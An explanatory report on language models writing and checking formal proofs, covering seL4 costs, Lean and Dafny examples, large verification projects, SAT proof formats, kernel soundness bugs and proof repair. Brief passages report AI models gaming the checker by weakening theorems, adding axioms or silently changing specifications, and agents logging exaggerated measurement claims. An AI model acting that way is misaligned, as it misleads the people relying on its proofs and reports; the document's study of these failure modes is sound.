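The project shows that one expert can produce a partly verified chip design in weeks. The evidence that verification saved work is much weaker, because Hickey did not have agents build the same system using only tests for comparison. The agents did measure the overhead of verification relative to other work, but they withdrew the figure the same day, after a second run changed it by a factor of 52. In one of the three runs, the measured overhead was between 10 and 100 times, the range that the original claim had ruled out.

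Hickey also reports that no incorrect proofs entered the record. The proof checker ensures this, but it can't determine whether the theorems were the right ones. The agents' error log runs to number 256, but it includes outdated citations and exaggerated claims about measurements. Agents caught these by checking each other's work, so some of the benefit did not come from formal verification.

The work still took a lot of human time. Hickey spent about 37 hours on it during the last 4.86 days, or nearly eight hours a day, including time spent only watching. The hardware and compiler work needed more frequent direction than the mathematics. Only 24% of its commits came during periods of at least an hour without human input, compared with 43% for the mathematics.

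Hickey's argument is most convincing where the specification is much easier to read than the design. A multiplier has a one-line specification, however complicated its gates are, so a proof can replace a lot of review. CHERIoT-Ibex already had a specification in Sail that the researchers could reuse with some changes. A new accelerator may have neither a short specification nor an existing one, and if its specification is nearly as long as its RTL, reading it could take as much time as reviewing the design.

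## Proofs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write most of the proof for a large verified system by hand. The best-known example is the seL4 operating-system kernel, for which *ai could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) repeats the usual figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Language models can now write much longer proofs than that within days.

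### What seL4 cost

Gernot Heiser, a computer scientist who helped develop seL4, calls that summary "quite incorrect" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude. People wrote about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines, and a program generated the rest. The 20 person-years include time spent building reusable libraries, such as those for arithmetic on fixed-size machine words. The verification itself took 11 person-years, which is still more than two hours per line of C. Langley (2026) adds in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel.

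Heiser also objects to comparing projects by their lines of proof per line of code. For example, someone verifying a function that sorts a list of integers might prove only that the output has the right length and is in order, but a function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output number to occur in the input rules that out, but still allows the function to turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each extra condition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so a low ratio may only mean that the researchers proved less.

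The ranking of two verified kernels, seL4 and CertiKOS, depends on which ratio is used. seL4 has 19 lines of proof per line of code and CertiKOS has 15. Per line of specification, seL4 has 34 and CertiKOS has 68. Neither ratio measures efficiency well if proof size grows with the square of specification size, as the study of large Isabelle projects found. By that rule, splitting a system into ten independent parts of equal size would cut the total work to a tenth, because each part would need only a hundredth of the original work. Heiser doubts that this would have reduced the work for seL4, because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else.

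### Propose, check and repair

A language model writes a proof much as it writes a program. It proposes a proof, the proof assistant checks it and returns an error message if something is wrong, and the model revises its attempt. For example, this Lean function doubles a number by repeatedly adding 2, and the theorem states that the result is correct:

```
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2

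theorem double_correct (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    simp only [double]
    omega
```

A model might first try `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, on its own. Lean rejects this because `omega` treats `double n` as an arbitrary number. The model then tries induction, which means proving the claim for 0, then assuming it holds for n (an assumption called `ih` here) and proving it for n + 1. Lean accepts the case for 0, but `omega` fails on the case for n + 1, and the error message lists `double (n + 1)` as an unknown. The model adds a line that replaces this term with `double n + 2`. The rest follows from `ih` by arithmetic, and Lean accepts the proof.

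Failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs. A model that proves a lemma in one try out of ten needs ten tries on average, and several copies can try at once. Breaking a proof into lemmas can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and the model has a 50% chance of proving each one. Writing the whole proof at once would succeed about one time in a million. If the model keeps every lemma that Lean accepts and retries only the others, it needs about 40 attempts at single lemmas.

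A model can also remove an error by weakening the theorem or adding the missing fact as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The people running the loop therefore have to set the theorem statement in advance and check which axioms the proof uses. They also have to allow for false theorems. Langley describes working on a proof for hours before realising that the goal was false. An agent that searches for a counterexample as well as a proof can avoid wasting some of this time, and the counterexample may reveal a bug in the program.

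Langley argues that the contents of a proof hardly matter once the theorem is right, because "only its existence matters". A clumsy proof establishes the theorem as well as an elegant one, whereas a clumsy program may be slow or hard to use. This suits language models, which can produce long and repetitive proofs that no person would want to write. The contents still matter when a proof is so long that it is slow to check, or when it is hard to repair after the code changes.

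The human share of proof work has shrunk quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an early version of the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person as its "project manager". Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that transactions accepted by a blockchain can always pay their fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, when agents were much less effective at such work. Category says it would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work, but it hasn't repeated the proof to check.

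### From short exercises to a textbook

In the vericoding benchmark (Bursuc et al., 2025), a model must write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the three sets contained different problems. On an older Dafny test, where models only had to add the missing proof annotations to an existing program, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

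CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems from the same year, also required the model to write the specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one. The first models tested completed almost none of the problems from start to finish. Agents that compile their work after every change are now the most effective approach to such tasks.

Most benchmark problems are short and don't depend on each other, which makes them a poor guide to larger systems. For *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs had models translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on formal reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean. More than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, so *lf-lean* better tests how models handle dependencies.

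A program called rocq-dove read each original statement and generated the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each translation. The model wrote the Lean version, and another tool converted it back into Rocq. The model then had to prove that the result matched the original. A grader checked that the proof was valid, established the required theorem and added no unsupported assumptions.

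The researchers counted two versions as matched only if they corresponded part by part. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a test of equivalence alone would accept "1 = 1" as a translation of "my compiler is correct".

When a model had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, successes fell by about a factor of three for each additional dependency, and no model succeeded with more than nine. The researchers instead gave the models the dependencies that had already passed, so each task covered only one new statement. The models then completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97%) without help. Of the remaining 39, six very difficult statements were holding up the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

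Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand and reports a 350-fold speedup. Nobody did the job by hand, and the 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the work of building rocq-dove. That work doesn't grow with the number of translations, though, because the tool can be reused on other Rocq code. The same approach could work for other changes that should preserve a program's behaviour, such as making it faster or reorganising its code.

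### Crash-freedom proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied language models to software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

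Each library already had small test programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to some of the library's functions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never test them all.

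Claude completed the proofs for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The proofs are about compiled RISC-V machine code. If an instruction loads a byte from the address in register `a1`, Claude has to show that `a1` always points to memory that the program may read. If the instruction is in a loop over the input, the proof needs an invariant such as `start <= a1 < end`, as it would in Dafny. The invariant is harder to recognise in machine code because the compiler has removed the variable names and may have reordered the steps. The advantage is that nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite the library in a language designed for verification.

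The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are about 1,100 times as long as the handwritten seL4 proofs. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

Heiser's warning applies to this comparison because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library that returned wrong answers without crashing could pass all of Anthropic's proofs. Anthropic's work was also easy to divide, since each entry point is a separate problem. The required property was the same for every library, so nobody had to write 123 different specifications. Amazon's billion daily policy checks have the same two advantages.

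Even so, the proofs exposed faults that fuzzing had missed. Claude identified and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library. These bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the number of lines, because fuzzers had already tested the libraries.

The guarantees cover only the code that the 239 entry points can reach. They also depend on a model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux that leaves out multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, which use different machine code. A proof about the RISC-V version makes a bug in the shared source code less likely but does not verify the x86 or Arm versions.

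In two other tasks, Claude had to prove more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython, the standard Python implementation. To test the description itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all in known edge cases.

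The random tests were necessary because Python has no precise written definition. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes an attempt to produce one. Agents rewrite CPython's functions in Lean line by line and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving theorems about it. A second agent must approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The project had also produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for bugs that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Unlike Anthropic's proofs about machine code, these proofs are about the Lean copies, so they apply to the real program only if testing has caught every relevant difference.

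### Part of Signal in four weeks

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes the system that produced them. One agent, guided by people, writes the specifications in Lean. Other agents then look for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. A formal description of the AArch64 instruction set, which most phones use, connects the specification to the machine code.

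The theorems cover two parts of Signal's protocol. In the PQXDH handshake, two people's devices agree on a secret key. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The proofs establish that this provides forward secrecy, so someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. They also establish post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become private again after an attacker has stolen its keys, as well as authentication and the secrecy of the handshake.

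Published line counts for the project differ. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the web description by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million lines", while the technical paper gives about 6.5 million. Both come from Google DeepMind, and Chaudhuri worked on both. The paper's figure is better to use because it is more specific and refers directly to the generated Lean code. The lower figure may come from an earlier count or leave out some of the files.

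The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people have to trust. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still about three times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

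The researchers verified a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. They did not verify the rest of libsignal, so the result does not show that Signal as a whole is secure. They also left out key generation, and the proofs assume that the keys are sound. A phone that generated predictable keys could expose every message without contradicting any of the theorems.

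The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic operations are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. Some are computational proofs, which show that an attacker running any program within realistic limits has almost no chance of succeeding. These cover only attackers with conventional computers. Against a future attacker with a quantum computer, the researchers proved only the secrecy of the handshake, using a symbolic proof. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable without the right key, so it can't reveal weaknesses in the encryption itself.

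As a test, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into the program. The system proved that each faulty version violated one of the symbolic security theorems, so those theorems rule out at least two mistakes that Signal's programmers made. Testing more old bugs would give a better idea of what the specifications miss.

### An operating-system kernel in 102 days

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students use to learn how kernels work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its kernel with Claude Code in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Zeldovich also contributed to Anthropic's study, so the two results are not entirely independent.

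The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It runs on eight processor cores at once. An interrupt can arrive at almost any moment, the disk controller can write to memory while the cores are using it, and the power can fail halfway through saving a file. The theorem covers every possible order of these events.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich made this manageable with concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns part of the machine's state. A function that holds a lock owns the data that the lock protects. Nothing else may touch that data until the function releases the lock, so its proof can ignore the other cores until then. This lets agents work on one function at a time, the kind of division that reduces the total work in Heiser's calculation.

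The final theorem describes what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem would be false if a bug in the memory management, scheduling or file system could produce any other output. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that must survive a restart.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything. A kernel that froze immediately after starting would satisfy it, so the researchers ran the system to confirm that it prints the text. They also did not prove that one program can't learn another program's secrets.

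The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 183 per instruction, more than five times the figure for Anthropic's crash-freedom proofs, which did not have to handle multiple cores or describe the program's output. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official RISC-V description that the proof relied on.

The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. If both researchers worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4. The choice of kernel alone probably can't explain such a large difference, especially as xv6's designers had not planned for verification. But xv6 is simpler in some ways than a kernel built for commercial use, the theorems differ, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on methods that did not exist when the seL4 team began. In April 2025, Heiser did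 not expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 at a much lower cost any time soon. The xv6 result makes his prediction seem much less likely to hold, though whether it contradicts the prediction depends on how similar the two kernels are.

The two researchers still did much of the design. They planned the overall method in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Rocq checked that the proofs led to the final theorem, so the researchers didn't have to inspect them.

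### Why writing a proof resembles programming

Donaldson expects language models to do little about state explosion, but he is more optimistic about using them to write proofs. He thinks writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard instance of an NP-complete problem. If he is right, models should get better at proofs as they get better at writing code.

Programmers usually have a reason to believe that a loop works, even if they never write it down, and a proof spells out that reason. Proofs are also structured like programs, so a person or model can divide a proof into lemmas, reuse results from a library and use error messages to find mistakes. Each lemma the checker accepts is permanent progress. A hard SAT formula may not allow this kind of partial progress, since an assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses can be far from a solution.

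Proof assistants also allow arguments that a SAT solver can't express. For example, clause learning needs an enormous search to prove the pigeonhole principle, which has a short proof by induction in Lean or Rocq.

In the worst case, though, writing proofs is just as hard. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, because any SAT formula can be turned into such a question. Some true statements may also have no short explanation. The cube-and-conquer proof about Pythagorean triples relies on a vast case analysis, and nobody knows a simpler argument. A program whose correctness depended on a fact like that would be hard to verify however good the model was.

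Such programs seem to be rare. The xv6 kernel and the libraries in Anthropic's study were not written with proof in mind, yet agents found proofs for them. These successes show that models can find proofs for many ordinary programs, but because the examples were selected, they don't show what share of programs this is true for. The strongest evidence against Donaldson's view would be a collection of ordinary, correct programs on which better models made no progress.

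### Extrapolating the growth in proofs

Recent projects have produced proofs at very different speeds. The xv6 proof grew by an average of about 16,000 lines a day and the Signal proof by about 230,000. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, or about 1.2 million a day. These rates show no trend over time, since the Fermat proof appeared first, in September, and the Signal proof last. The rate depends on how many agents run at once, how wordy their proofs are and how much someone is willing to spend.

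Theorem Labs tried to measure progress by how long a person would need to write the programs that models can both write and verify. It concluded that this time is growing faster than expected and catching up with the equivalent time for unverified programs. But the estimate is based on only four benchmarks, and *lf-lean* itself is the main reason for the faster growth.

If the volume of proof that models can produce doubled every two months, it would grow 64-fold in a year and about 4,000-fold in two. If the number of verified libraries grew at the same rate, Anthropic's 123 would become nearly 8,000 after one year and about half a million after two.

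Whether this could continue depends on what is causing the growth. Some gains happen only once, such as when the first proof about a RISC-V program establishes lemmas about how each instruction behaves, which later proofs can reuse. If this cut the cost of every later proof to a fifth, it would account for less than five months of growth at the assumed rate. Spending can't keep doubling for long either. A project that started with $100,000 and grew only by increasing its budget would need $6.4 million after a year and about $410 million after two. Only better models or better methods could sustain the rate for years, and there are so far too few comparable measurements to tell how fast those are improving.

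The same growth in proof also covers less when programs get larger. Sixty-four times as much proof could cover 64 times as many separate libraries of similar size. But if the length of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length, that much proof would cover only one connected system with a specification eight times as long. If the amount of proof doubled every two months, the size of the specifications that models can handle would then double every four months.

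The first libraries were also convenient because they already had fuzz tests that the researchers could turn into specifications. Extending the method to thousands of similar libraries within a year or two seems realistic. The same pace is much less certain for multithreaded programs, or for theorems about what a program computes, because someone must first state those theorems.

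## Checking proofs, and checking again when code changes

A proof checker processes every step of a proof without having to search for anything, but machine-written proofs can have millions of lines. The work also recurs, because a proof applies to one version of a program and any edit may invalidate it.

### A SAT proof, line by line

If a SAT solver finds a solution, one pass through the formula is enough to check it. If it reports that no solution exists, it can write a proof file. The file is essentially a list of the clauses the solver learned, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true.

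In a format called LRUP, each line contains a new clause, its number and a list of hints, which are the numbers of the earlier clauses that imply it. The earlier example of clause learning had six clauses and a solution. With "a or not c" as a seventh clause, it has no solution, and the proof takes three lines:

```
formula:
1.   not a  or  not c  or  d
2.   not d  or  e
3.   not a  or  not d  or  not e
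4.   not a  or  c  or  d
5.   a  or  b
6.   a  or  not b  or  c
7.   a  or  not c

proof:
8.   not a  or  not d      hints: 2, 3
9.   not a                 hints: 8, 1, 4
10.  (empty clause)        hints: 9, 5, 6, 7
```

To check line 8, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, so a and d are both true. Clause 2 then forces e to be true, which makes every literal in clause 3 false. The assumption is therefore impossible, so clause 8 holds in every solution. The checker handles lines 9 and 10 in the same way, except that line 10 needs no assumption. Clause 9 makes a false, clause 5 makes b true, clause 6 makes c true, and clause 7 is then false.

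*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains that each line can stand for a series of resolution steps, which keeps the file compact. The hints make the file longer, but with them the checker doesn't have to search the entire formula for useful clauses. They also show which lines an edit would break. Without clause 5, for example, line 10 fails but lines 8 and 9 remain valid.

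In *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026) gave the single-core solver CaDiCaL up to 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. Checking a proof never took more than a few minutes, and the median proof was about half a gigabyte. Some proofs are far larger. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced one about Pythagorean triples that took up almost 200 terabytes. Just reading it at one gigabyte a second would take more than two days.

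### Proofs from thousands of cores

When solvers share clauses, each solver's proof depends on steps in the others' files. An earlier method collected all the necessary steps in one file after the search. On 1,520 cores, assembling the file took about as long as solving the formula. Checking it took about twice as long, because the checker had to read the file from start to finish on one processor.

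PalRUP, a format from Götz and colleagues, keeps the proof in separate files, one written by each solver. A solver adds a line to its file whenever it imports a clause from another solver. Each file has its own checker, which first accepts the imported clauses without proof and checks everything else. It then sends each imported clause to the checker for the solver that supposedly learned it, and that checker confirms that the clause is in its file.

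Clauses from two solvers must not justify each other. PalRUP prevents this by requiring each learned clause to have a higher number than all its hints, because a clause in a circular argument would need a number higher than its own.

The table gives results for formulas without solutions. CaDiCaL had 5,000 seconds per formula and the parallel solvers had 300.

| Method | Cores | Proofs written | Median size (GiB) | Largest (GiB) |
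|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 1 | 156 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Single combined file | 768 | 152 | 1.2 | 130 |
| PalRUP | 48 | 136 | 3.4 | 54 |
| PalRUP | 768 | 155 | 33 | 797 |
| PalRUP | 3,072 | 154 | 128 | 2,011 |

PalRUP's proofs are larger because they include every clause that any solver learned, while the combined file leaves out clauses that the final argument doesn't use. The largest proof came from a formula with only 273 variables, which took 258 seconds to solve and 127 to check.

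Writing the files slowed the search by 13% to 24%. For formulas that took over a minute to solve, checking added an average of 11% on 48 cores, 29% on 768 and 48% on 3,072. The share rises with more cores because the checkers have more clauses to exchange. Checking a large parallel proof now usually takes less time than finding it. The PalRUP checker does not yet have a correctness proof.

Mallob, the parallel solver that Götz and colleagues used, can also check its reasoning during the search. Each solver sends its new clauses and hints to a checker process, which returns each valid clause with a fingerprint that only the checkers can compute. Other solvers can use the clause once their own checkers have confirmed the fingerprint. Live checking adds about 21% to the running time, which Götz and colleagues estimate is a third to a half of PalRUP's overhead, but it leaves no file to recheck.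 *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving* (Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues, 2026) extends live checking to incremental solving.

SAtRes also entered a version of Mallob with live checking in the 2026 SAT Competition and reports that it performed significantly worse than the winning version. The live-checking version used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat, so the difference in performance doesn't measure the effect of checking alone.

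### Checking millions of lines in a proof assistant

Smith reports 180 million lines of proof for Anthropic's library study, or about 750,000 per entry point. Rocq has to process all of them, even though nobody has to read them.

A kernel can check a fully detailed proof very quickly. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that a new kernel, con-leche, can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Lean's developers count more than 270,000 theorems in the library, so each takes about three milliseconds of processor time on average.

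Compiling a proof from its source code is more demanding, because Lean first has to run the tactics that generate the detailed steps. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that an attempt to compile it on an ordinary machine quickly ran out of memory, but succeeded after Anthropic provided a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Although anyone can in principle recheck such a proof, few people own a computer powerful enough to do it.

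### Several kernels for one proof

The kernel is a program too, and a bug in it could let a false theorem through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that, from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 eventually leads to 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check some parameters in certain data type definitions. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a short example of the bug.

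Lean users can guard against such bugs by rechecking proofs with an independent kernel, but the false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a kernel written in Rust. That version did inspect the parameters that Lean's kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept a faulty expression in the proof. nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

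Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent kernels are worthwhile. They need a complete record of each proof, which takes up a lot of memory and which Isabelle doesn't normally keep. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura answers that the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it, but only because someone had found the second bug in time.

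AI has made such bugs easier to find. Lean's September release fixed three more kernel bugs found by adversarial testing with AI, according to Lean (2026). The next version came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Under the supervision of Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a Rust translation of con-leche, so a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

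In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to. The extra protection also takes little compute, since con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

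### When the program changes

Updating a proof can take far more work than checking it. Re-verifying seL4's reply capabilities, which let a program answer a request from another program, took about a person-year. Eleven such features would have taken as much work as the original verification.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis anticipated the problem in 1979. Donaldson quotes their warning that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". They argued that a determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it would stay the same afterwards. But programmers constantly modify real programs, and the three saw no reason to expect the second verification to be easier than the first.

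For seL4, the second verification took about a tenth of the original effort, but the change added only a single feature, and small updates add up. Suppose a team can verify ten systems a year, and keeping each one verified takes half the original effort every year. Once it has 20 systems, upkeep takes all its time and it can't verify new ones. If AI made both kinds of work ten times as fast, the team would still reach a limit at 200 systems.

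Another premise of the 1979 argument was that a proof takes years, but the proof for the xv6 kernel took 102 days. If agents could do the same work in a few hours, a company could redo the proof from scratch after every major change, even if each new proof was no easier than the first.

### Contracts between modules

Programmers can limit the damage from a change by giving each function a contract that other functions' proofs can rely on. This Dafny example calculates a price in cents after a discount:

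```
method Discount(price: int) returns (d: int)
  requires price >= 0
  ensures 0 <= d <= price
{
  d := price / 10;
}

method Checkout(price: int) returns (total: int)
  requires price >= 0
  ensures total >= 0
{
  var d := Discount(price);
  total := price - d;
}
```

The proof of `Checkout` uses only the contract of `Discount`, which guarantees that d is at most the price, so the total can't be negative. If a programmer raises the discount from a tenth to a fifth, the verifier has to check only that the new version of `Discount` still satisfies its contract. The proof of `Checkout` remains valid.

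Suppose the programmer changes the discount to a flat 500 cents. For a price of 300, this violates the contract, and the verifier reports an error in `Discount`. The programmer can fix it by capping the discount at the price, which again leaves `Checkout` unaffected. The programmer could instead weaken the contract to `d >= 0`, but the verifier would then have to recheck every function that calls `Discount`, and `Checkout` would fail because its total could be −200.

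If each function in a program has five callers, changing a function's body means rechecking only that function, however large the program is. Changing its contract means rechecking the function and its five callers, and more functions if the callers' contracts have to change too.

### Where module boundaries fail

Contracts save work only if they are simpler than the code and change less often. In a tightly connected system such as seL4, a new feature can change many contracts at once.

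A proof may also cover only one way of using a module. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small library that opens a buffer, reads from it and closes it. The library's fuzz test reads once from each buffer. A proof based on that test, like the proofs in Anthropic's study, would correctly show that the test never crashes. But the library mistakenly limits each read to the buffer's total size instead of the number of bytes left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte buffer and then asks for another 40, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

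A developer could therefore trigger the bug by changing a program to read twice, without editing the "verified" library. A contract for the read function could have exposed the bug. If the precondition allowed any position within the buffer, the proof would have to cover reads that start in the middle.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with verification harnesses, which can make any legal sequence of calls with any legal values. They used AI agents to write harnesses for 29 libraries, then checked the harnesses by hand. Testing with the harnesses exposed new bugs. Proving the libraries safe is harder than testing them, because the proof has to describe a library's stored data after any number of calls. The team has published the harnesses as proof challenges for others.

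Proofs about machine code can also be harder to reuse after a small edit, because the compiler may rearrange much of the program. Each program in Anthropic's study was a single file that included all the libraries it used. When Claude fixed a bug, the system generated a specification for the new file, which Claude then had to prove. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared libraries among the improvements the method still needs. Without such reuse, a fix to a compression library used in 50 verified programs could require updating 50 proofs.

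### Verification on every code change

Some projects already run verification tools automatically whenever someone proposes a change. The Rust standard library project runs four such tools, and four more are under review, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. The project needs several because each suits different code. Bounded model checkers such as Kani work well on straightforward functions, while VeriFast can handle data structures with many pointers. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with contracts, and more than 50 VeriFast proofs.

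After an edit, an automatic tool like Kani can repeat its search from the beginning, so rechecking usually takes only computing time. A person or an agent has to step in only when a check fails or times out, though with an unstable solver this can happen even when the code is correct.

Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, while programmers rewrite it in Rust and add optimisations for particular processors. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, where the proofs have to cover each new version. Slides by Lean's developers quote Son Ho, who works on the project at Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The slides give no figures to support this. Cryptography is also a favourable case, because a faster version of an encryption function still has to compute the same published algorithm, so the specification can stay the same.

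### Repairing proofs with AI

If a proof breaks, a language model can start from the old version and the checker's error messages. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the rules of the borrow checker for Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. Claude repaired broken proofs, reused successful patterns and handled routine cases. The 39,000-line project took 27 working days, and Sergey estimated it would have taken five to six months without AI. This suggests the work went four or five times as fast, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from repairs. Sergey still had to supply new proof ideas, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

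*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a researcher who works on the verified compiler CertiRocq, describes larger adaptations. Claude Opus 4.6 used an existing proof about one compiler step as a guide for proving a different step correct. Claude wrote about 7,800 lines in four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. Language models then extended the new proof to a more complex source language and to a stronger theorem that also covers programs that never stop. The researcher reports "frustration and limitations" in this second stage but gives no times or success rates. GPT-5.4 did considerably better than Claude on these extensions.

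Both projects are single cases, reported by experts who could guide the models when they got stuck. To measure proof repair properly, researchers would need to follow a series of real code changes and record how often agents restored the proofs, how long it took and how much help they needed.

Proof repair is easiest to delegate when the theorem stays the same, because the proof checker can confirm the result without human help. But *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that many, and perhaps most, changes to ordinary software also change its specification. If a shop starts offering refunds, for example, a theorem that totals are never negative may have to change. The CertiRocq researcher warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem silently, so someone has to review the new theorem, even if an agent can repair the proof in minutes.

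## Wrong specifications and unproved assumptions

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted or whether the assumptions are true of the real program.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Dafny accepts this method:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
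{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no element of the output be larger than a later one. An empty list has no elements to be out of order, so the method meets the postcondition for every input. The proof is correct, but the method throws away all the data. As in Heiser's sorting example, a full specification must also require each value to occur equally often in the input and the output. In Dafny, this takes one more line:

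```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

For lists of integers, the two conditions together allow only one output.

This mistake is easy to make. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* warns that complete specifications are hard to write, but its example test for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written specification for a function that swaps the case of letters. For lowercase input, the postcondition requires only that the result be some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would meet it. The verifier accepted this specification and also accepted `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

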